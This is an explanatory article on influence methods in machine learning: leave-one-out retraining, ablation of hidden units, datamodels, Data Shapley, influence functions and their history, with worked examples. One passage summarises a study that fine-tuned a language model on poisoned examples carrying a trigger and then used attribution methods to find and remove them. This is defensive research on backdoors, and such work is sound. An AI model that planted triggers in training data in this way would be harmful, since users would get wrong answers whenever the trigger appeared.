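# Influence methods: tracing a model's predictions to training examples and measuring the importance of hidden units

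## What the two kinds of influence measure

Influence methods are techniques for explaining what a trained neural network does. They estimate how the network's output would differ without one of its training examples or one of its internal parts. Training data attribution scores each example by how much it contributed to a chosen output. In ablation, a researcher replaces the value of a hidden unit, one of the network's internal elements, with an uninformative value and records the change in output. The two practices have different histories and largely separate literatures, but the underlying measurement is the same, and a small network is enough to demonstrate this.

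### A small image classifier

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so it enters the network as 3,072 numbers. One layer of 100 hidden units sits between this input and the ten outputs. Each unit multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This result is the unit's activation, which varies from photograph to photograph. The output layer computes ten raw scores (logits), each a weighted combination of the 100 activations, and a final formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

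The network's parameters are its weights and biases, which stay the same for every picture after training. This network has 308,310 parameters. AlexNet, an image network that did much to establish the approach, has 60 million in eight layers (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). Networks like AlexNet are convolutional, which means that a small filter slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Researchers often treat a feature map as a single hidden unit.

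Training sets the parameters. The network starts with random values and receives 10,000 photographs, each with a label such as "dog". For each photograph a number called the loss records how poor the prediction was. Here it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.80 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.10 costs 2.30. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a training example z under parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that makes the average over all n examples as small as possible:

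L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Every training step moves each parameter a short distance against its slope. With a slope of 2.0 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. After many thousands of steps, the loss nearly stops falling and training ends. In practice, each step uses a few randomly chosen photographs and the starting values are also random, so two runs on the same data end with somewhat different parameters.

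### Two questions about one picture

The trained network receives a new photograph and gives "dog" a probability of 0.80. This prediction is the query, the output we want to explain. We want to know which training photographs caused the network to label the picture a dog, and which hidden units that label depends on.

Photograph 4,117 in the training set shows a spaniel on a lawn. To measure its effect, a researcher deletes it, trains a new network on the remaining 9,999 photographs and tests that network on the query. If the probability of "dog" is now 0.72, the query's loss has risen from 0.22 to 0.33, and the difference, 0.11, is the photograph's leave-one-out effect. (These figures are invented, and one photograph in 10,000 would usually matter far less.) Deleting instead a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" might raise the probability to 0.85 and lower the loss to 0.16, an effect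 of −0.06. The effect is positive for an example that supported the prediction and negative for one that worked against it.

To measure the importance of a hidden unit, the researcher keeps the training data and the trained parameters unchanged. She fixes the activation of unit 37 at zero and runs the query again. If the probability of "dog" drops to 0.50, the loss rises by 0.47 to 0.69, and this increase is the effect of the ablation.

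Each procedure consists of an intervention, an outcome and a difference. The comparison is with a counterfactual, meaning a network that does not exist but would have existed under the intervention. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give the general form for training data. Let B(q; θ) be the outcome measured on query q, such as its loss, and let θ′ be the parameters that result from the intervention. The influence is then the average value of

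B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)

where the average smooths out the randomness of training. The same subtraction describes an ablation if the second network is the original one with a unit silenced. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this kinship runs through the whole field, and that methods for data and for components share most of their techniques while their communities use different words for them.

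The two effects have the same form but measure different things. After the spaniel photograph is removed, the model is retrained, so all 308,310 parameters can change, and the model may learn most of the same things from other photographs of spaniels. After unit 37 is removed, the model is not retrained. The activations in later layers change, but the weights there remain fitted to a network that contained the unit. The leave-one-out effect therefore measures how much the photograph mattered to the outcome of training, while the ablation effect measures how much this particular trained network relies on the unit.

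A researcher can mix the two by removing part of a network and then training it further, but this changes the result. In an early example, *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla deleted individual parameters from a network that read handwritten digits. When they retrained the network after the deletions, its error stayed almost the same until about 1,500 of its 2,578 parameters were gone. Without retraining, the error was higher. The result with retraining shows that a much smaller network can do the same task, but it is weaker evidence about what the deleted parameters did in the original network.

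The two methods also require different amounts of computation. Scoring all 100 hidden units for one query requires 100 runs of the trained network, which takes seconds. Scoring all 10,000 photographs exactly requires 10,000 complete trainings. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a 2025 paper on the approximations that replace retraining, treats retraining for each example as infeasible in most cases. Much of the research on training data attribution is therefore about estimating influence, whereas researchers can usually carry out an ablation exactly and then have to decide what the result means.

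### Resilience

A network's resilience is the degree to which its output stays the same when a unit is removed or disturbed, so a small ablation effect means high resilience. How resilient a network appears depends on which outcome is measured. In the example, removing unit 37 lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.50, but "dog" probably remains the top answer because nine other animals share the remaining half. If so, a count of correct labels would show no damage, even though the loss roughly tripled.

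Networks commonly withstand the loss of a single hidden unit. Mozer and Smolensky were among the first to measure this. In *Skeletonization*, they trained small networks with more hidden units than the task required, then removed units one at a time. They had expected a network to spread its solution over all the available units, but performance often stayed above their criterion after a removal, even without further training. Morcos and others, whose work Barrett and colleagues review, later found that image classifiers that generalise to new pictures withstand more deletions than those that have memorised their training set.

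Removing a single hidden unit or training example measures what it adds to everything that remains. A small effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it. Two units may carry the same information, so that the model performs well without either one but much worse without both. Similarly, if a training photograph has an exact duplicate, deleting one copy changes little.

### What influence is not

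The best-known way to explain an image classifier is attribution to input features, which scores the parts of an input by their effect on the output. In the occlusion method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a researcher covers patches of the image with grey squares and notes how the prediction changes. A saliency map then displays the patches or pixels that mattered most. This method too makes a change and measures its effect. If covering the animal's ears lowers the score for "dog" from 0.80 to 0.35, the ears mattered. The researcher still does not learn which training photographs led the network to respond to ears, or which hidden units carry the response. Zhang and colleagues point out that different kinds of attribution may even seem to conflict. For example, the input scores may give no sign that a model relies on a sensitive feature, while an examination of its neurons finds a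 biased pattern.

Similarity is easier to confuse with influence. A quick way to try to explain the dog prediction is to compare the query's hidden activations with those of every training photograph and display the closest matches. The matches look convincing because they resemble the query, but the comparison doesn't account for what the network learned from each photograph. Suppose two nearly identical pictures of a terrier are labelled "dog" and "cat". Their activations, and therefore their similarity scores, are almost the same, although the first picture pushed the network towards "dog" and the second pushed it away.

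Li and colleagues show that a common similarity score, the inner product of two feature vectors, equals the effect of one small, artificial update that raises the model's output on the training example regardless of its label. Similarity therefore measures a counterfactual effect, but one that has little to do with how the network was actually trained.

They also tested how well each method could find mislabelled training examples. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 after corrupting labels at a rate of 20%. Each method then ranked the photographs by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 other pictures with trusted labels. In the top tenth of the similarity ranking, 21.9% of the photographs were mislabelled, against 19.7% for a random ranking. TracIn, a method that follows gradients through the training run, reached 83.1% when the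 outcome was the logit of the correct class. It reached only 53.7% when the outcome was the loss, so the performance of a causal method can depend heavily on the choice of outcome.

Finding wrong labels is a hard test for similarity, which ignores labels, so that test alone can't show that similarity is useless. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on science questions that included poisoned examples, which paired a trigger in a certain context with a wrong answer. Other examples contained the same triggers in harmless contexts, with correct answers. Similarity found the poisoned examples far better than chance on average, though its results varied widely between training runs. It also flagged 21% of the harmless trigger examples, about twice the rate of random selection. TracIn, with the logit of the answer as its outcome, flagged 0.1% of them.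 When the researchers removed the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retrained the model, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%. Retraining gave evidence that removing the examples removes the behaviour, which a similarity ranking alone cannot provide.

### Where the methods came from

Both kinds of measurement are older than deep learning. Measuring the influence of data comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which is the rate at which an estimate shifts as a tiny amount of extra data is added at a given point. As that point moves further out, this rate grows without limit for an ordinary average but levels off for a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes.

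Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned to outright deletion. He measured how far the fitted coefficients of a regression move when one observation is absent, and he showed that nobody has to refit the regression to find out. His distance D for an observation is

D = (t² / p) × (variance of the fitted value / variance of the residual)

The residual is the gap between the observed and the fitted value, t is that gap divided by its standard error, and p is the number of coefficients. One of his examples relates American employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables, so p = 7 including the constant. The year that fits worst is 1956, with t = 1.83, but its variance ratio is only 0.49, so D is 0.23. For 1951, t is 1.64, but the ratio is 1.60 and D is 0.61, the largest in the data. The worst-fitting year is therefore not the most influential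 one. Similarly, in a neural network, the training example with the highest loss need not be the one that most affects a given prediction.

Cook and Weisberg later combined Hampel's derivative with the search for influential cases in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*. Deng and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang with bringing influence functions to deep learning. Cook's shortcut is exact because linear regression has a closed-form solution. Neural networks have no such solution, so the corresponding formula is an approximation.

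The study of hidden units grew out of the study of brains. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged, and experimenters have made lesions in animals for the same purpose. Silencing one neuron at a time is much harder in living tissue. In an artificial network, as Barrett and colleagues note, a researcher can silence any neuron and record the response of all the others. Training data attribution is possible because she can also know every stimulus the network has received, which a neuroscientist cannot know for an animal.

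The engineers who took up the idea in the late 1980s wanted smaller networks. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it, and removed the least relevant units. They explained that the size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor substitute because large effects may cancel each other, or the units that receive them may already be saturated. In one test, they gave a network four inputs, but it needed only input A. Input B was partly correlated with the right answer, and its average weight was 1.23, compared with 3.15 for A. The relevance scores were 5.36 for A and almost zero for B. Le Cun and colleagues applied the same definition to single parameters and used the second derivatives of the error to estimate the effect of each deletion without performing it. Their predictions were good until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters,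 after which the error rose more than predicted.

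## Stating the question and retraining to answer it

The spaniel photograph had a leave-one-out effect of 0.11 on the dog prediction. To get that figure, the researcher chose to use the loss as the outcome, remove a single photograph, and compare a single pair of networks. Different choices can change the size of an effect and even the ranking of training examples, so she has to make these choices before computing anything.

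### The outcome, the thing removed and the model

The loss is a natural outcome to measure because training minimises it, but it hardly changes when the network is already confident. Suppose that removing another photograph lowers the probability for an easier picture from 0.99 to 0.98. The loss rises by only 0.01, although the probability on wrong answers has doubled. For the dog picture, where the probability fell from 0.80 to 0.72, the loss rose by 0.11. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by more for the easier picture (0.70) than for the dog picture (0.44).

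In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) chose the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. With two classes it equals the log-odds, and with ten it ignores every wrong class except the one with the highest logit. They rejected the simplest outcome, whether the predicted label is correct, because it discards the network's confidence and because their planned linear fit does not suit a binary outcome. A supporting example raises the margin but lowers the loss, so researchers who work with margins or accuracies subtract the result without the example from the result with it. A positive score then still means that the example supported the prediction.

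Deng and colleagues list the negative log-likelihood of a text as an outcome for language models. This is the sum of the losses on the text's tokens (words or pieces of words). For image generators, they list measures of how well the model predicts the noise in a picture. These outcomes measure how readily the model would produce a given output again, but not what it would have produced instead.

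The training data removed can be a single token, a passage, a document, a group of documents or an entire domain, according to Deng and colleagues' survey. The right size depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a labelling error needs the effect of a single record. A novelist who suspects a model of imitating her needs the effect of removing all her books at once, which is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each book separately.

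The question may also be about either one particular network or the average over all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. A developer whose deployed model has misbehaved wants to know about that model. Ilyas and colleagues ask about the average because networks can behave very differently even when they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. Retraining suits the question about the average better, because a retrained network differs from the deployed one due to both the missing photograph and a new random start, and a single comparison cannot separate the two effects.

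### The noise in leave-one-out retraining

Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one photograph. Suppose that networks trained on all 10,000 photographs give "dog" an average probability of 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and that removing a certain photograph lowers the average by 0.005. If the researcher trains one network with the photograph and one without it, the difference between their probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.07, fourteen times the effect. She is therefore almost as likely to get the sign of the effect wrong as right.

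Averaging helps slowly. With N runs in each arm of the comparison, the standard error of the difference is

0.05 × √(2/N)

To bring this down to 0.0025, half the size of the effect, she needs N = 800. An effect half as large would need N = 3,200. She can reuse the 800 runs on the full dataset for every comparison, but each photograph needs 800 runs of its own, which makes 8 million for the 10,000 photographs in the training set. At a minute per run, that is about fifteen years of computing. Even if no photograph had any effect, about 450 of the estimated effects would differ from zero by more than two standard errors by chance.

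### Influence on a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness as part of the question. In their account, training draws a network at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The influence of an example is the difference between the distribution of outcomes with it, X, and the distribution without it, Y. They consider several ways to measure that difference:

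- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y), which is the leave-one-out effect averaged over runs;
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X);
- Wasserstein influence, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other.

Suppose that five runs with a photograph give "dog" probabilities of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and five runs without it give 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.98. Both averages are 0.80, so the mean influence is zero. The Wasserstein influence is 0.11, because the predictions vary more without the photograph. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small synthetic regression problem. Removing the training point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the results much more uncertain, and a different point had the largest mean influence. For a network that reads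 handwritten digits, they also predicted which examples to remove to make results vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

One method trains a set of networks on the full data, estimates how each would shift if a given example were absent, and compares the shifted outcomes with the originals. This avoids retraining for every candidate example. In a test on concrete-strength data, the distribution it predicted for a smaller training set was closer to the retrained distribution than the original was.

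Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions, which estimate effects from gradients without retraining, predict leave-one-out results poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that noise in the retraining can cause a low correlation. In the invented example, if the true effects of different photographs vary by about 0.005 and the researcher retrains once for each, even a perfect estimate of the average effects would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with her results. The reply removes one piece of evidence against influence functions, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, which would require a test with many runs. In a small-scale test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, common attribution methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well.

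### Training on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each of the 8 million networks supplies evidence about one photograph only. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to make every network count for every example. They wanted to know how far image classifiers memorise their training labels, and they defined the memorisation of example i as

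P(network labels i correctly after training with i) − P(network labels i correctly after training without i)

A clear photograph of a bee scores near zero because the network can learn to recognise it from other photographs of bees. A mislabelled photograph scores near one because the network can produce the wrong label only if it was trained on that photograph. Computing both probabilities for a test picture instead of for training example i gives the influence of i on that picture.

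Feldman and Zhang train thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. For each example, they subtract the accuracy of the networks not trained on it from the accuracy of those that were. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on any given example and 1,200 are not. They prove a bound on the estimate's error, which gives a typical error of at most 0.035 for 4,000 networks and 0.049 for 2,000. The direct method would need millions of runs to reduce the error to even 0.1 on a dataset of 50,000 examples.

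They trained 4,000 networks each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random selection of the same size, so the memorised examples included useful ones. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which one training photograph strongly affected one test photograph. When they left out all the training photographs in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test photographs fell from 72% to 45%. With the same method, they also found 35 pairs on MNIST, where an earlier attempt with direct leave-one-out retraining had found none.

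The list of pairs was fairly stable. Two separate estimates on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each, selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs and had about 82% in common. Feldman and Zhang also tried a version that was 720 times faster, in which they trained the body of the network once on all the data and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This version failed, finding only 38 examples with memorisation scores above 0.25, where full retraining had found 18,099. The body had already learned from every example, so leaving an example out when retraining the last layer did not really remove its influence.

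The subset method measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining, namely what an example adds when 30% of the data is missing. This reduces the problem with duplicates, because a photograph's exact copy is absent from about 30% of the subsets, and in those the photograph gets full credit.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues turned the same kind of data into a predictor. For one query, they represent each random subset as a list of ones and zeros that records which training examples it contains. They train a network on the subset, record its margin on the query, and fit a linear formula to many such results:

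predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over all examples i in the subset

This formula is the datamodel. Each weight θᵢ is the score of one training example, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the weights of its examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so each query has 50,000 weights, most of which should be close to zero. The fit therefore includes a penalty on the total size of the weights (the lasso). A datamodel fitted without the penalty on 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than one fitted with it on 10,000.

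The same networks can be reused for every query, but the method needs many of them. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. Each network on half the data took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. A machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take it about a week. Few models train this quickly, and a large language model can take weeks or months to train once, so the method is impractical for models of that size.

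Datamodels predict the behavior of small classifiers very well. On new random subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the real margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset. A harder test was to delete chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs from the full dataset, because the datamodels had learned from random halves of it. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96.

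Ilyas and colleagues then used the weights to look for the smallest group of training photographs whose removal would make the average network misclassify a test photograph. For a fifth of the 300 test photographs they tried, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training photographs was enough. The best alternative method they tested would have required removing more than 600. They checked these groups by deleting them and retraining, and the networks did make the mistake for over 90% of the test photographs. However, datamodels based on different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal, which would not happen if training were truly linear in its examples.

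### The linear datamodeling score

Random subsets also provide a test for methods that never retrain. Park and others introduced this test, the linear datamodeling score, in *TRAK* (2023), and it has become a common measure of accuracy. For one query, adding up the attribution scores of the examples in a random subset gives a predicted outcome for that subset. Training networks on several such subsets gives the actual outcomes. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for data attribution, defines the linear datamodeling score as the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes.

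Suppose there are five subsets. The attribution method ranks their outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the retrained networks rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. For m subsets, the rank correlation is one minus six times this sum, divided by m(m² − 1), so here it is

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. In practice, the tester uses many more subsets and averages the score over many queries.

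The score compares only ranks, so a method is not penalized for overstating every effect tenfold. The test also removes large random portions of the data, often half, and a method may predict the results well without identifying the single most important example. Noise in the retraining lowers the score. With the same attribution method, *TRAK*'s scores were lower when the test used one network per subset than when it averaged five. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers averaged over the same number of runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the score amounts to a ranking by mean influence, and propose versions that compare changes in variance or in the whole distribution.

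### Data Shapley

An example's effect depends on which other examples are present, and it is not obvious which set of companions to choose. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, average over all of them. They borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among the members of a team. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on subset S, such as its accuracy on a test set. The Data Shapley value of example i is

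φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all subsets S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of subsets without i that have the same size as S)

Ghorbani and Zou do not fix the constant that multiplies the formula; if it is 1/n, the values of all examples add up to the total gain from training. They derive the formula by requiring that an example that never changes performance gets zero, that two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and that when performance is the sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

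For example, a training set might contain two identical photographs of a spaniel, A and B, and one photograph of a terrier, C. Without data, the model's accuracy is 0.50. Adding one or both spaniel photographs raises it by 0.20, and adding the terrier raises it by 0.10, so the full set gives 0.80. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each a value of zero. For A, the formula adds 0.20 for the empty subset, 0 for the subset with only B, 0.20 / 2 for the subset with only C, and 0 for the subset with both. The sum is 0.30, and a third of this is 0.10. B and C also get 0.10 each, so the three values add up to the whole gain of 0.30.

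Computing Shapley values exactly requires a training run for every subset of the training examples, and 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling random orders of the examples. For each order, they train on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, and credit each example with the improvement from adding it. When performance comes close to that of the full dataset, they stop and assign zero to the remaining examples in that order. They repeat this with new orders until each example's average credit stabilizes. A single order can still require as many training runs as there are examples, so the experiments used small datasets or retrained only a model's final layer. A later method estimates Shapley values within one training run.

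In one experiment, 100 of 1,000 clothing photographs were deliberately mislabelled, and the examples were then inspected in order from lowest value to highest. Data Shapley found the wrong labels early, while leave-one-out scores did about as badly as a random search, both here and with a spam filter. Leave-one-out probably did badly because accuracy on 1,000 test cases often does not change when one training example is removed.

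The method also works for groups of training examples. Ghorbani and Zou used it to value the data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and found that Nottingham's contribution was clearly negative. Older patients were more likely to have a diagnosis in the full dataset, but Nottingham's data showed no significant age difference between patients with and without one, which may be why it misled the model.

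Data Shapley may not be the right average. The formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so an example's value depends as much on what it adds to a handful of others as on what it adds to a nearly complete dataset. That may be a fair way to divide a payment, but predicting what would happen if a company deleted a document from its training set requires the leave-one-out effect. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly according to their data's scores.

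### Attribution decay

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to remove training data exactly without retraining. Their paper (*Nature Communications*, August 2026) concerns diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built each model as an ensemble of smaller components and trained every component on a different slice of the data. To find out what the model would have produced without a certain image, they switch off the components trained on it, which is in effect an ablation, and generate the picture again. The technology site Diario TI adds that the slices overlap and that the text prompt and the starting noise stay the same, so random differences between training runs do not affect the comparison.

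The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. They removed either a single image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reproduces an example in which the model had been trained on the work of 744 artists, and the researchers generated the same picture again without each artist in turn. They call the distance between the original and the most different alternative the counterfactual radius, which is the largest effect that any single source had on the picture.

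The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by the same proportion. This pattern is called attribution decay. A decline in the largest effect is more striking than a decline in the average, because a larger dataset offers more sources to remove and so more chances of finding an influential one.

Switching off a component also removes what it learned from the other images in its slice, so the method might not isolate the effect of the one source. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale and found the same decline. One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, but the decline persisted when they held the removed share constant. The ensembles produced images about as good as those of 24 conventional models trained on the same data, but did very poorly when data was scarce.

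Diario TI reports that when Dai and Gifford attributed each generated picture to the most similar training image, the estimated share of false attributions rose with the size of the dataset. This strengthens the case against using similarity as evidence of influence, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain a close match that had no effect on the picture.

Dai goes further, arguing that if no single removal changes the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece of data. This follows if influence means the leave-one-out effect, but that definition misses the effect of removing several examples together. Removing either of the two identical spaniels alone has no effect, yet the model loses 0.20 when both are removed, and Data Shapley gives each of them credit. Similarly, a picture may stay the same when any one artist's work is removed but still depend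 on a style that fifty artists share.

Attribution decay does not rule out memorisation either. It is a trend across many outputs, and according to Diario TI, Dai and Gifford accept that particular outputs can remain attributable even when the training set is large. If the training set contains many copies of a photograph, a model could reproduce it almost perfectly and still show no effect when one copy is removed.

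Dai and Gifford did not test commercial image generators, whose training sets can be far larger. According to MIT, whether large language models show the same decline is an open question. There is some reason to expect exceptions in text, since a name or date may occur in only one document, which no other document could replace.

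## Computing an influence function step by step

An influence function needs only the trained model and its training data, whereas the methods above all need either many training runs or a model built from removable pieces. It estimates the leave-one-out effect using the slope of the loss on the query, the slope of the loss on the training example, and the curvature of the loss over the whole training set.

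### Deriving the formula

Deleting an example is an abrupt change, and calculus works with gradual ones. The derivation therefore starts by changing the weight of the example z by a small amount ε, which adds a term to the average training loss:

L(θ) + ε × ℓ(z; θ)

Every example already has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this sum. The trained parameters are then θ(0), which we write as θ.

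At a minimum every slope is zero. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this means that

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

The left side stays at zero for every small ε, so its rate of change is zero too. At ε = 0 that rate has two parts. The parameters shift at the rate dθ/dε, which changes ∇L by H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The second term grows at the rate ∇ℓ(z; θ). Setting the sum of the two to zero gives

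dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

If this rate holds all the way to ε = −1/n, removing z moves the parameters by about

(1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

By the chain rule, the change in the query's loss is the gradient of that loss times the shift:

rise in query loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇ℓ(q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the products. Researchers usually drop 1/n because it is the same for every example. The influence score is then the gradient of the query loss times the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the example's loss.

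As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive score marks an example that supported the prediction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention and notes that the best-known version has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to an example instead of removing it.

That version comes from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who also showed why the Hessian matters. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian the formula rates every training 7 as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. With the Hessian, many of the 7s were harmful, because the formula then accounts for the other training examples. Removing one example moves the parameters little in a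 sharply curved direction, where a shift would raise the loss on many of the others. The same gradient produces a larger shift in a flat direction.

### A regression with three points

The calculation can be checked by hand for a model with a single parameter, y = θx, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The loss on a point is half the squared error, ½(y − θx)², so its gradient is −x(y − θx) and its second derivative is x². The best θ is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 23/14, or about 1.643. The Hessian is a single number, the average of x², which is 14/3, so multiplying by (1/n) × H⁻¹ is the same as dividing by 14.

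At the third point the model predicts 4.929 instead of 6. The error is 1.071 and the gradient is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214, so removing the point should move θ by −3.214/14 = −0.230. The two remaining points lie on the line y = x, so refitting without the third gives θ = 1. The actual shift is −0.643, almost three times the estimate. The estimate for the first point is much closer to the true shift (0.046 versus 0.049).

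With (2, 4) as the query, the model predicts 3.286, so the loss is 0.255 and its gradient is −2 × 0.714 = −1.429. The estimated effect of removing the third point is −1.429 × −0.230, a rise in loss of 0.328. The refitted model predicts 2, so its loss is 2.000 and the true rise is 1.745.

| Point removed | Estimated shift in θ | True shift in θ | Estimated change in query loss | True change in query loss |
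|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.046 | 0.049 | −0.066 | −0.066 |
| (2, 2) | 0.184 | 0.257 | −0.262 | −0.235 |
| (3, 6) | −0.230 | −0.643 | 0.328 | 1.745 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the points correctly, but the largest true effect is more than five times its estimate. The true changes in query loss add up to 1.444, while the estimated changes add up to zero, as they would for any query, because the gradients of the training examples sum to zero at a minimum.

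### Leverage

The estimate for the third point is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. The sum of x² is 14, and the third point contributes 9 of that. Removing the point leaves 5, so the true shift is −3.214/5 = −0.643.

The point's share of the curvature, 9/14, is its leverage, h. In linear regression, dividing the estimated shift by 1 − h always gives the exact shift. The first point has a leverage of 1/14, so dividing by 13/14 changes its estimate only slightly, from 0.0459 to 0.0495. Cook's distance also uses leverage, because its variance ratio equals h/(1 − h). The year 1951, with a ratio of 1.60, had a leverage of 0.62.

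The correction makes the shift in θ exact, but not the change in the query's loss. For the third point, the chain rule now gives −1.429 × −0.643 = 0.918, about half the true rise. The rest comes from the curvature of the query's loss, which a straight-line estimate leaves out. Computing the query's loss directly at the corrected θ avoids this error. For the first point, the correction makes the chain-rule estimate slightly worse, −0.071 instead of −0.066, because the error in the shift had nearly cancelled the error from leaving out the curvature.

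Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same idea beyond linear regression. For each example they recompute the curvature without it and take one step towards the new minimum. In logistic regression this again amounts to dividing by 1 − h, with

h = p(1 − p) × xᵀ H⁻¹ x

where x is the example's list of inputs, p is its predicted probability and H is the sum of the examples' Hessians, not their average. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add up the rescaled shifts of its members.

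They tested this on five binary classification tasks with photographs, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitting the model. Plain influence functions usually underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled ones came close in nearly every case. The result also helps explain why plain influence functions often rank groups correctly despite underestimating their effects. If all examples have similar leverage, every estimate is too small by about the same factor. When leverage varies, the ranking can also be wrong, as it was in a task that separated cats from dogs.

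Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Plain influence functions should therefore work best when examples greatly outnumber parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins found this pattern with film reviews, where the plain estimates got worse as they reduced the number of training examples. However, they tested only logistic regression on fixed features, and the rescaled method still requires the inverse Hessian.

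### Multiplying by the inverse Hessian

For the animal classifier, with its 308,310 parameters, the Hessian has about 95 billion entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 380 gigabytes, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of 10¹⁶ operations. Fortunately, the score does not require the inverse itself, only its product with the query's gradient:

s = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(q; θ)

This inverse-Hessian-vector product, s, is a list of just 308,310 numbers. Each training example's score is the dot product of s and that example's gradient. For each query, the researcher solves one hard problem, finding s, and then computes one gradient per training example. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that this second stage can also take a substantial share of the computation, because a search for the most influential examples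 must cover the entire training set.

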